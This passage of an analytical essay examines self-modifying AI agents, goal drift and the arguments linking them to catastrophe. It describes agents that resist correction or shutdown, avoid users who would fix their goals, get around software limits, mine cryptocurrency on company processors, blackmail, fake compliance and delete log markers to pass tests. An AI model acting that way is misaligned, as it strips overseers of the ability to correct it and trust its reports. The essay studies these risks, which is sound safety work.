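A hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goals it will hold at that time. It therefore does best by installing a goal that gives every situation a score of 1. With a discount factor of γ, the total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which no other course of action can beat. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility to 1 by typing a command. After that, it no longer cares about chess. In the worst case, it cares only about staying switched on and preventing anyone from restoring the old goal.

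An ignorant agent judges the future by its current goal, but it predicts that future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions. It therefore gives the same value to two actions that do the same thing in the world, even if one of them also ruins its goal. Because it has no reason to either seek or avoid self-modification, it may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also scores by its current goal, but it takes into account that the changed agent will behave differently. Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy such an agent later adopts will still choose the best actions by the original goal. In their proof, the agent starts out choosing optimally by that goal. A successor that would choose worse in some possible situation would lower the expected score, so the agent does not install it. Any successor it does install must therefore choose equally well, and the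 same reasoning applies at the next step. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents would decline to change their utility functions under some usual assumptions. Everitt and colleagues read him as showing that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself, whereas their theorem covers all optimal policies, which makes it more useful for safety.

### One choice, three agents

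Suppose the maintenance agent's current goal is reliability. Plan A, repairing the slow database queries, scores 0.7 under that goal. A possible replacement goal is to have few recorded incidents. The agent could easily score 1.0 under the replacement by no longer recording incidents, but that outcome scores only 0.1 under the current goal. For simplicity, assume each option has a single outcome, with no discounting.

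| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.7 | 1.0, because the new goal scores the easy outcome | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.7 | 0.7, because it expects to carry out plan A either way | Either |
| Realistic | 0.7 | 0.1, because the current goal scores the easy outcome | Keeps its goal |

If the ignorant agent happens to switch, the company gets the outcome worth 0.1, although the agent expected 0.7. All three agents have the same information about the two outcomes. They differ only in which goal they use to score the outcomes and whose later behaviour they predict.

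Agents built on language models don't calculate any of these quantities explicitly, but their evaluators can still be compared with the three types. The replay program that approved the five-minute alarm rule checked for missed outages but did not predict how the changed agent would choose its next goals. In that respect it resembled the ignorant type, even though it applied the right goal.

A realistic agent will sometimes replace its goal knowingly. Omohundro listed three exceptions to his claim: a utility function that refers to its own contents, one that takes up too much storage, and, most importantly, one that the agent can usefully show to somebody else. Suppose a hosting firm offers cheap servers only to agents whose goals visibly give weight to the firm's interests, and those servers would raise the maintenance agent's score on its current goal from 0.7 to 0.8. The realistic agent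 switches because doing so serves its current goal. Miller and colleagues argue that such a change requires other parties who matter to the agent and who can at least partly observe its goals. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maker gives weight to its programmers' desires so that they will not turn it off, and later to the flourishing of humanity so that other people will not fear it. Later still, it uses considerable computing power to search itself for any hidden mechanism that might switch it back. It changed its goal because the change served the old one, but it now judges by the new goal and therefore treats a return to the old one as a threat.

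### What the theorem needs

The guarantee for realistic agents depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know how each self-modification will affect its later behaviour, and it must choose perfectly. Its beliefs about the world and its scores must not depend on the modifications themselves. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent, so it does not rule out an agent cheating by changing what it observes. Everitt and colleagues note that their realistic chess player might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. The coding agent that deleted the markers from its log did something similar.

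Perfect choice is the assumption that fails most dangerously. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent fall short of the best choice by up to a small amount ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the most that the agent can lose, up to a constant factor, is

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) ).

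With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, any agent can earn at most 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.93 at step 44, and the full 10 from step 67 onward.

Discounting explains the growth. The agent tolerates any choice whose value is within 0.01 of the best. Viewed from the first step, discounting shrinks the value of everything from step 67 on by a factor of about a thousand, so losing it all lowers the total by less than 0.01. An agent that can rewrite itself may therefore adopt, at the first step, a successor that will be useless by step 67. An agent that cannot rewrite itself cannot commit to this, and it reaches step 67 with its goal intact.

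Mistaken knowledge is much less harmful in this model. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01, the corresponding bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 10, and it does not grow with time. The agent keeps acting on a nearly correct standard and rejects any change that looks worse by that standard. This suggests that carelessly accepting changes can do more damage than having a slightly wrong goal.

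Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect agent deteriorates like this. They also assume that the agent can make any change and that no human ever corrects it. But their result means we cannot assume that an almost perfect agent will keep almost all of its original goal.

### Small losses that multiply

Goals can also drift through revisions that each look acceptable. If every revision keeps 95% of the previous goal and the losses compound, the agent keeps 0.95ⁿ of the root goal after n revisions.

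| Revisions | Kept from the previous version | Kept from the root goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% |

A review gate could reject any revision that keeps less than 90% of an earlier goal. If it compares each revision with the version just before it, it passes all twenty and would pass a thousand more, but if it compares each one with the root goal, it rejects the third.

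These numbers are illustrative. There is no agreed way to measure whether one goal keeps 95% of another, and real losses need not multiply. The total loss would be smaller if one revision restored what an earlier one removed, or if several damaged the same part of the goal. But the difference between the two gates does not depend on the exact numbers. Limiting the size of each revision does not limit the total change unless something also makes the revisions shrink or pulls the goal back.

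For the comparison with the root goal to work, somebody must keep the root goal where the agent cannot edit it, and whoever makes the comparison must still read it as the company meant it. A root goal of "keep the service reliable" is little help if the reviewer is a model that has since learned to count a four-minute outage as reliable service.

### Four kinds of goal change

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, distinguishes four problems, including that last one. The paper is about general intelligences that learn, and not all of its cases involve an agent deliberately editing itself.

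In motivation drift, the agent comes to value something new. People do this constantly, as when they start to want money because it predicts good things. A maintenance agent that has often seen quiet alarms accompany good service might start to aim for quiet alarms. In representation drift, the stated goal stays the same but the agent's understanding of its terms changes, as when "outage" comes to mean only an outage longer than five minutes.

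The other two kinds are deliberate. Motivation hacking means editing the system that assigns value, so that the agent scores well whatever happens, as the hedonistic chess player does. Representation hacking means editing the agent's picture of the world so that its goals appear to be met. The paper's example is an agent that values fluffy bunnies and decides that simulating them is easier than looking after real ones.

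Herd and colleagues' main finding is that the remedies conflict. Designers could prevent motivation drift by hard-coding the goal and never letting anything that merely predicts success become a goal itself. But the agent will keep learning after that, and its later concepts may not match the ones the designers used. A goal spread over many associated values is more likely to survive such changes. For example, a Christian who loses their faith often goes on helping the poor because they have come to value it in itself. However, spreading value this way also allows motivation drift and makes both kinds of hacking easier, since a good simulation shares so many features with the real thing.

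They also doubt that judging every action by the current goal would fully prevent motivation hacking, partly because the agent would have to predict the state of the world that follows from each option and then score it. This takes far more computation than using a learned sense of what usually works. They suggest a compromise in which the agent uses this learned sense to direct its thoughts and uses prediction and scoring to choose its actions. Their argument rests on psychology and design principles and has not been tested by experiment, but it reveals a gap in the percentages above. Comparing every revision with the root goal can catch motivation drift, but representation drift may leave the goal's wording unchanged, so a reviewer comparing the texts would find a 100% match.

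### Losing the ability to learn from correction

If an agent's goal has changed, people can try to correct it, provided that the agent still learns from correction. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026; first circulated in 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it will. The paper starts from a standard guarantee in learning theory, which says that if a learner sees enough independent examples, a rule that works on them will probably work on new examples from the same source, whatever that source is. The guarantee requires a limit on the learner's capacity, which is roughly the number of arbitrary cases its rules could fit exactly, because a learner that can fit anything may only memorise the examples.

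Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for a self-modifying agent if and only if one fixed limit covers the capacity of every version the agent could turn itself into under its own policy for accepting changes. An edit can raise the agent's performance now while removing the conditions under which it could learn later, a conflict they call the utility–learning tension.

Suppose an engineer shows the maintenance agent forty alarms that it should not have skipped. If its alarm rule can hold only five conditions, the agent has to make a general change to the rule to satisfy the engineer. If the agent has given itself unlimited room for exceptions, it can list the forty alarms and change nothing else. It will then pass a retest on those forty but still skip the next similar alarm.

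Under the proposed remedy, an edit must both improve results on examples held back for checking and keep the agent under a fixed cap on capacity. In the alarm example, the cap would block the unlimited list of exceptions even if the list improved the score.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of examples, so a system can lose the guarantee and still learn. Large neural networks, for example, often learn general rules even though they have ample capacity to memorise their training data. Forty corrections may still be enough, but an engineer can no longer count on it.

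*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a more direct route to the same end. An agent receives two signals, reward for its task and correction from people. As it edits its own learning rule, the weight on correction shrinks toward zero while the weight on task reward stays high. If every edit halved the weight on correction, five edits would leave about 3% of it. The agent would keep improving at its task and would look healthy. This can happen without any hostility to people, if correction tends to lower the agent's reward and its rule for accepting edits favours reward. The paper reports a small synthetic study in which visible competence stays nearly constant while correction loses its effect, but it does not claim to have confirmed this in deployed systems.

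Neither argument requires the agent to choose its own goals, so both apply equally to a self-modifying agent that works only on assigned tasks. Everitt and colleagues had noticed a related problem that does involve the goal. If a realistic agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself to stop learning, because further learning would lead its successors away from its present goal.

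### Goals about how goals may change

The main reply accepts that goals will change and tries to govern how. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Ben Goertzel (2024) proposes giving a system metagoals, which are goals about its own goals. A goal-stability metagoal steers the system toward a state where its top-level goals hardly change. A moderated-evolution metagoal lets them keep changing, but only at a moderate pace. He prefers this to making part of the system unchangeable, because he expects the changeable parts to find ways around the fixed ones.

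In the simplest version, d measures the distance between two sets of goals, G(t) is the system's goals at time t, and N is the interval between revisions. The metagoal requires, for some c below 1, that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N)).

Each revision must be no larger than a fixed fraction, c, of the one before it. This partly fixes the weakness of checking only against the previous version, because the total change is now limited and the goals eventually settle. They may still settle far from the root goal. If the first revision moves the goals by 0.1 and c is 0.9, the total change can approach 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0, ten times the first step. If c is 0.5, the limit is 0.2.

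Goertzel uses fixed-point theorems to argue that a system could settle in this way. He describes the system by a probability distribution over all its possible states, which include its goals, and writes F for the process that turns the distribution at one time into the distribution one interval later. A fixed point is a distribution that F leaves unchanged. The system may still be active there, and random events will still shift its goals slightly, but the distribution stays the same.

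One of his theorems, the contraction mapping theorem, requires the process F to bring any two starting points x and y closer together, so that d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) for some fixed number c below 1. The system then has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting point. Brouwer's theorem requires only that F be continuous, so that small differences in the input do not produce jumps in the output, and that it map a convex, compact set into itself. (A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and in ordinary finite-dimensional space a compact set is bounded and includes its edge.) At least one fixed point then exists, but the theorem gives no general method for finding it. Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's result to spaces with infinitely many dimensions.

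A real system could easily meet Brouwer's conditions. A computer has finitely many states, and the probability distributions over them form a convex, compact set. If the chances of passing from one state to another stay constant, F is also continuous. So a fixed point exists for any such machine, including a maintenance agent that has settled into hiding its incidents. The conditions are easy to meet because they don't restrict which goals the system ends up with; only the metagoal does that. They also require the system's surroundings to behave consistently. When the booking company launches a new product, F changes, and the old fixed point may disappear.

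The contraction condition is much harder to meet because it covers every pair of starting points, and no engineer can test them all, although Goertzel suggests that contraction on average may be enough. If the condition holds, every starting point leads to the same place, so two copies of the system with opposite root goals will end up with the same goals. The company's root goal would then have no influence on the result, unless the process of change contains that goal in a form the system does not revise.

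Someone must also define the distance d. A measure based on wording would put "keep incidents low" misleadingly close to "keep recorded incidents low", and a measure based on effects would require predicting everything the agent might do. In Goertzel's most flexible version, the system may also gradually revise the metagoal and the distance measure, so the standard for judging changes can itself change.

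He calls his treatment semi-formal, only sketches the proofs, and says that nobody will fully solve the problem in any general and realistic way. The proposal is best read as a way to slow changes in goals, which would be valuable if people used the time to examine the goals.

### Goals that repair themselves

By 2026, Goertzel was running a group of agents that revised the details of their own goals. In *Goals That Grow Back*, he changed the proposal to measure how far the system is from securely holding its intended goal, instead of comparing each revision with the previous one. He calls a goal stored if a sentence somewhere expresses it, stable if the system's deliberate changes do not drift away from it, and possessed if the system would regrow it after losing it. His test for possession is to delete the sentence and see whether the goal returns and controls behaviour again. He expects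 that in most present systems it would not.

Whether a system possesses a goal depends on a web of memories and links from which it can rebuild that goal. Goertzel argues that the system needs both this web and a checkpoint for deliberate changes. Forgetting and corruption bypass the checkpoint, so without the web they gradually erode the goal. The web alone is also not enough, because a single approved change can be too large for the system to recover from.

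When changes, damage and repair happen together, the outcome depends on whether repair undoes more disruption than each round adds. Suppose that every round pushes the system 0.05 further from its goal and that repair then removes half of the total distance. The distance never exceeds 0.1. If repair instead removes a flat 0.04 each time, the distance grows by 0.01 per round and reaches 1.0 after a hundred rounds. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how the same small change can be harmless in one system and ruinous in another. Goertzel concludes that a checkpoint should approve or refuse a change according to how well the system has recovered from previous ones.

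This is a better answer to drift than the 2024 version because it keeps the intended goal in the comparison. Engineers could also test it by damaging a copy of an agent and timing its recovery. When Goertzel wrote the essay, he had developed the mathematics in conversation with his agents and Anthropic's model Claude, but he had not yet run such a test. He expected experiments soon. The scheme also assumes that the repair rules and memories still describe the right goal, although they are parts of the system that changes.

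A reader's comment below the essay raises a more basic problem. The measure detects movement away from the goal but doesn't distinguish damage from justified correction. A system that is good at repairing its goals might therefore treat a correction from its operators as damage and undo it.

### When the stable goal is the wrong one

Every method of keeping goals stable has the same difficulty. The theorem from Everitt and colleagues applies to whatever goal the agent begins with, and they say that their realistic agent will resist if its designers specified the first utility function incorrectly and later want to change it.

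*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates the choice with a small grid world. An agent can move rocks or diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. Other squares let the agent change the function on its own.

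A standard agent that maximises the reward it observes changes its reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The realistic agent judges by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks, even though that goal is a mistake. A third agent also judges by its current function but plans as if that function could never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

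The agent that gets the right result thus closely resembles the ignorant one, and the blindness that makes it correctable also leaves its goal unprotected against accidents. The paper therefore bases the choice between the two designs on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. To decide, a designer must judge how likely the original goal is to be wrong.

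A fourth design is meant to avoid the choice. The agent's fixed aim is to satisfy the user's real preferences, and it treats instructions as evidence of what those are. In the grid world, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible to learn more about those preferences, then gathers diamonds. It does this only if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. The designers still have to decide in advance which sources the agent should trust and how it should interpret them. If they get this wrong and the agent protects its way of learning, it will resist attempts to correct the mistake.

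## From changed goals to catastrophe: the premises and the objections

If a booking company's maintenance agent starts hiding outages, the company has a bad agent, but hardly anyone else is in danger. To get from a changed goal to a catastrophe, the argument needs four further premises:

1. A goal that a system sets for itself can be harmful even though nobody intended any harm.
2. Many different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and improving oneself.
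3. A self-modification can make a system more capable and remove a restraint on it in the same step.
4. Without review, people learn about a change only after it has shaped further changes.

Even if all four are true, the system must also be capable enough to do enormous damage, and people must fail to stop it.

### Harmful goals that nobody intended

Bengio supports the first premise with cases where a person gives an AI system a decent goal and the system adopts a terrible subgoal. A system told to fix climate change, for example, might conclude that people are the main obstacle and design a virus to kill them. He claims only that a system smarter than all humans could behave this way if its goals do not guarantee human well-being. Engineers may learn to give AI systems safe goals, but Bengio replies that nobody yet knows how, and that a large difference in power can turn a slight mismatch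 of goals into serious harm.

He compares such systems to corporations. Society wants companies to supply useful things without hurting anyone, but the instruction it can write down is closer to "maximise profit while respecting the law". Companies find loopholes, and some lobby to change the laws meant to restrain them, even with people working at every level. The comparison is a fairly good fit for an agent that revises its own goal.

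In Bengio's cases, the harmful subgoal follows from a task. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, describes implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Explicit agency, by contrast, comes from a program that repeatedly prompts a model to act until the task is done, so anyone who reads the program can see it. The paper traces implicit agency to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and trying not to die. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting coherently to get results.

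LawZero's main example from outside the laboratory is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. In December 2025, researchers there reported that the agent had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites tests in which models faked compliance, disabled oversight or resorted to blackmail. It concedes that parts of these tests were contrived, and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. Most of the studies identify an unintended goal without establishing its cause, so the claim that implicit agency is the single cause of all these behaviours is still a hypothesis. LawZero has a stake in that claim because it is developing an alternative design called Scientist AI.

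Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the best-known examples of misdirected goals involve very simple systems, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys and went on collecting keys it did not need. A model trained on most of what people have written is much less likely to misunderstand its task so badly. Thorstad tested this with a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

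The reply shows that the model could recognise the mistake, which the key-collecting agent could not. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with tools and a long task, and the Alibaba agent did not need to misunderstand anything to cause trouble. Thorstad's objection is more effective against the claim that the harm would be severe. He points out that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned. The first premise is only that self-set goals can be harmful, without specifying how often or how badly.

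### Subgoals that many goals share

The second premise is meant to explain why the outcome would be severe. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, preserving oneself and one's goals, and acquiring resources among the common subgoals. These subgoals are called convergent because they help with almost any final goal. The maintenance agent would benefit from spare servers and better code whether its goal was a reliable service or merely a short list of recorded incidents. Because self-improvement is a convergent subgoal, an agent that sets its own subgoals has a reason to start modifying itself.

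The best-known formal support is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define the power of a situation s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across the goals it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, γ discounts later rewards, and E averages over possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the total finite. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give the agent at least as much power under most ways of distributing a given set of rewards among the states.

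A simplified count shows why an agent would avoid shutdown under most arrangements of rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of ten other states. Each of the eleven states has a different reward, every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely, and the agent is patient enough to head for the best state. Shutdown is the best state in only one in eleven arrangements, so the agent stays on in about 91% of them.

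Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has a hundred states, then by the same count the agent goes there in 100 of 110 cases, again 91%. Either engineers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. The second is more plausible, but then counting states is weak evidence of whether a real agent would avoid shutdown. A real agent also acts on the values it has, and most rearrangements of those values may never arise from training.

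Thorstad's more basic objection is that most arguments establish only that power may help an agent achieve its goals. They don't establish that the agent may therefore pursue some power, or that it may pursue so much that it permanently disempowers humanity. Catastrophe requires the last of these claims. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

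Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the premise. He models an agent that maximises expected utility, assumes nothing in advance about which outcomes it prefers, and finds that power is a convergent subgoal in several precise senses. He also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. More servers and wider access to customer data would both give the maintenance agent power, for example, but which gives it more depends on its goal. The premise predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, so it is more informative about the systems people fear most than about a booking company's agent.

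*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that punishing an agent whenever it seeks power may not work, because power often produces results that earn rewards. Training may instead teach the agent to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

Thorstad is reluctant to rob a bank because of his other values, which he cannot delete, but a self-modifying agent might be able to delete its own. If its evaluator rewards results and never checks for fairness, an edit that weakens the agent's concern for fairness can pass. This makes the protection Thorstad relies on less dependable, though it does not show that the agent would seek world domination.

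### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

The argument so far depends on the premise that an agent able to improve itself would do so. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the standard reasons for humans to fear advanced AI and argues that they apply to AI systems too. If humans should fear a more capable system with different goals, so should an AI system that is about to create one.

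Suppose an AI system, AI1, makes paperclips and considers building a better version, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own goal, and that goal counts only the clips each system makes itself, the two will compete for metal. AI1 could instead have both systems trained and scored by a single shared function, but AI2 may still come to value something other than what the function rewards. For example, AI1 might have learned to bend wire and come to value bending, while AI2 discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The company would get more paperclips, but AI2 would take AI1's metal and would not value bending. AI1 cannot simply copy its real values into AI2, because they are spread across billions of weights that no one, including AI1, can read.

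Whether AI1 stops depends on the order in which three abilities appear: recognising this danger, improving itself, and giving an improved version the right goals. Salib argues that recognising the danger is easiest and getting the goals right is hardest, so an AI system would see the risk before it could improve itself and would wait until it had solved the problem of goals. He predicts that AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence the outcome. Competition might still push them to keep improving themselves, as it pushes AI companies to keep improving AI, but he thinks AI systems could cooperate more easily than people, for example by showing one another their code.

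The argument works only if AI1 has a goal by which to judge AI2. Salib says that AI1 should reject a successor that is misaligned from AI1's perspective "at the moment of decision", and he excludes systems that lack even a basic model of their goals. An agent whose goals may change later still has goals now, so it can have Salib's reason for caution if it foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current goals. The realistic agent in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues meets both conditions, but their hedonistic and ignorant agents do not, so they have no such reason.

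The maintenance agent's new alarm rule also looks nothing like the creation of a rival, because it changes only a line of instructions and leaves the language model the same. Salib's case is strongest for retraining and weakest for small edits of this kind, whose effects on later goals are hard to foresee. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the rules for which descendants survived, so an agent's reluctance would have had little chance to affect the outcome. Salib gives good reason to doubt that a coherent agent would leap to superintelligence at the first opportunity, but much less reason to expect an unreviewed loop to stop by itself.

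His forecast has also been partly tested. As he expected, models could explain the dangers of AI well before they could do much AI research. By September 2026, according to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development. The pause he predicted has not happened so far, although a model doing assigned research under supervision is not quite the independent agent Salib had in mind.

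### More capable and less restrained

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed support for the third premise. It ranks agents on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the next three levels, the model chooses among paths, then tools, then how long to continue. At the top level, it creates and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. On the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent on the top level might write code to get around the block. The ability that lets the maintenance agent write a faster restart script would also let it write that workaround.

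Mitchell and colleagues gathered claims about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and the news, then sorted them by the values at stake. They judged how benefits and risks change with each level of autonomy. In their analysis, risks to safety, security and privacy rise as people cede control, while efficiency and assistance can improve or suffer. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. Their classification is based on reasoning, not accident measurements. Risk may not increase at every step for every task, and a person who takes back control can also make mistakes.

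Their fully autonomous agent doesn't have to set its own goals or modify itself. In their sample code for the top level, it takes a user's request, writes a program for it and runs the program. It can discard each program after running it, so it doesn't need to change its own code. They contribute the point that a limit written in software works only to the extent that the agent can't write other software to get around it.

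Critics can reply that most changes harm a system before they make it dangerous. The evidence for this is fairly good and includes the Darwin Gödel Machine's many failed self-edits. Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. If an agent cannot tell good edits from bad ones, a long series of edits should make it worse at everything, including causing harm.

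Testing changes this, though, because a test discards only the failures it measures. An edit that stops the maintenance agent from restarting servers will fail a test of restarts, but one that stops it from reporting outages may pass. The coding agent that deleted the markers from its log, for example, still ran well enough to get a perfect score. If even a few passing edits weaken some restraint, the damage can build up over many edits, as small losses to a goal do. Testing the restraints themselves would help, but a high rate of failure does not protect anyone if the evaluator removes only the harmless failures.

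### Finding out too late

A delay in noticing a bad change matters more when the system changes quickly. Roughly,

later changes built on the mistake = time until someone notices ÷ time between changes.

If an engineer notices the faulty alarm rule after 28 days and the agent modifies itself once a week, four later changes may depend on the rule. If the agent works ten times as fast but the engineer still takes 28 days, forty changes may depend on it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interviews with AI researchers suggesting that automating their work could speed up progress by a factor of two to twenty. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, proposes judging human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. He warns that engineers who cannot keep up become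 "rubber stamps", so requiring their approval does not guarantee that they examine the changes.

Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error. The incident shows the value of checking before an irreversible act, although it did not involve a self-modifying system.

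There are reasons to expect slower cycles. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that building a new model involves many kinds of specialist work, and that some of it is hard to automate, such as negotiating for a collection of papers that nobody has digitised. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that experiments in having models train and improve new AI systems had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Slower cycles mean fewer later changes, and people may also be able to undo the changes that do occur. For example, the booking company can restore last month's version of the agent if it has kept a copy.

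These replies make a runaway process less likely, and they are more convincing for a booking service than for a laboratory training its next model. But restoring the old agent does not recover data on outages that nobody recorded, and it may not remove everything the changed agent passed on. Digi24's *Scenariul care se apropie încet de realitate*, a Romanian report based on one by Axios, describes a finding by Anthropic researchers that some unwanted traits may pass from one model to another through training data. People can therefore manage a late discovery only while they have good records and a clean earlier version, and the harm can still be reversed.

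### Who objects to the whole combination

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, comes closest to arguing against AI that both sets its own goals and modifies itself. In 2023 he warned only about self-modification, saying in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* that an AI able to modify its own code takes a human out of the loop. In a later clip, transcribed in Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI chief warns future systems may need "military-grade intervention"*, he combined that ability with setting its own goals, acting autonomously and gathering its own resources. He thought that stopping such a system might take military-grade intervention within five to ten years. In his 2025 essay *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he rejects systems that improve endlessly "for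 whatever purpose" they eventually arrive at. He explains little about how self-modification and self-set goals make each other more dangerous.

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, offers part of the missing explanation in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). If people ask each AI to build a better one, they may also ask it to refine the definition of "better", so its descendants may differ greatly from it. He adds that this difficulty also shows how hard it is to start such a process. In Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*, Schmidt foresees computers "deciding what they want to do" and says that people should think seriously about unplugging a system once it can improve itself. The Mail & Guardian's opinion article *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) mentions self-improvement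 alongside the end of an era in which people set every machine's goals.

Most other warnings concern either an AI system's goals or its ability to modify itself, but not both. LawZero writes about unintended goals. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Mint that autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", but his objection does not depend on the system choosing its own purpose. Bengio has warned about both, though *How Rogue AIs may Arise* bases its argument on goals and subgoals.

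### The danger of an assigned goal

A self-modifying system with an assigned goal may already be as dangerous as any system this argument describes. In Salib's example, the owner of a paperclip factory gives an AI system its goal, and the system ruins the planet pursuing it. The AI cancer researcher in Russell's example also does harm while following instructions. Bengio adds the simpler possibility that someone who wants to kill a great many people tells a capable AI system to do it. In that case, a system that keeps its assigned goal is worse than one whose goal drifts.

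This is hard to dispute as a claim about the worst outcome, since extinction would be just as bad if humans had assigned the goal. The combination of goal-setting and self-modification matters more for the chance of preventing that outcome. An agent that still accepts its assigned goal has a reason to correct itself when an engineer points out a mistake, whereas one that has replaced the goal may treat the correction as an obstacle. This advantage disappears if nobody reviews the system, and an agent with an assigned goal may then do just as much damage before anyone checks it.

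### What people would give up

Preventing AI systems from choosing goals would also have drawbacks. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) argues that agents learn by acting, because they find out where their expectations were wrong. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess and Go as its developers removed human input and let it play against itself. The paper also notes that animals and people revise their final goals as well as their plans, and that fixed responses make an agent less able to adapt and explore. Waiting for approval can be dangerous too, since a driverless car has no time to consult anyone before avoiding a crash.

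Anthropic expects AI that can build itself to bring enormous good in science and health care, although The Indian Express' *What happens when AI starts building AI?* also quotes the company's warning that people might lose control. Researchers could benefit greatly from a system that asks questions nobody has thought of. A strict rule that people must choose every question would prevent some discoveries, and patients would lose the benefits.

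Still, AlphaZero never chose what counted as winning. Its success supports letting a system choose its means and practice tasks under a fixed standard, which is also how Absolute Zero works, but it does not directly support letting a system revise its purpose without review. In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler expected strongly self-modifying agents to become less useful even as they became easier to build, since the world would probably have very capable AI by other means first. If he is right, most of the benefits do not require the most dangerous design, but the case for some freedom in choosing tasks remains strong.

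### What the combination adds

None of the four premises requires an agent both to set its own goals and to modify itself. Self-set goals can be harmful in a system that never changes, and convergent subgoals, so far as they exist, arise from assigned goals too. Having both abilities strengthens the second premise, because the agent can then act on the subgoal of self-improvement and remove the values that would have limited its other subgoals. The third premise requires self-modification but not self-set goals, as in the example of the deleted markers. A self-set goal strengthens this premise when a restraint seems to obstruct the goal, because the agent then has a reason to remove a restraint it might otherwise have removed only by accident.

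Combining self-modification with self-set goals strengthens the fourth premise most. If a self-modifying system works on assigned goals and people discover a mistake late, they have several changes to undo. If the system also sets its own goals, the mistake may have determined what it tried to do next, which problems it looked for and which changes it counted as improvements. The engineer who finds the five-minute rule after a month then has to work out what the agent would have noticed without it.

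## What experiments and incidents show

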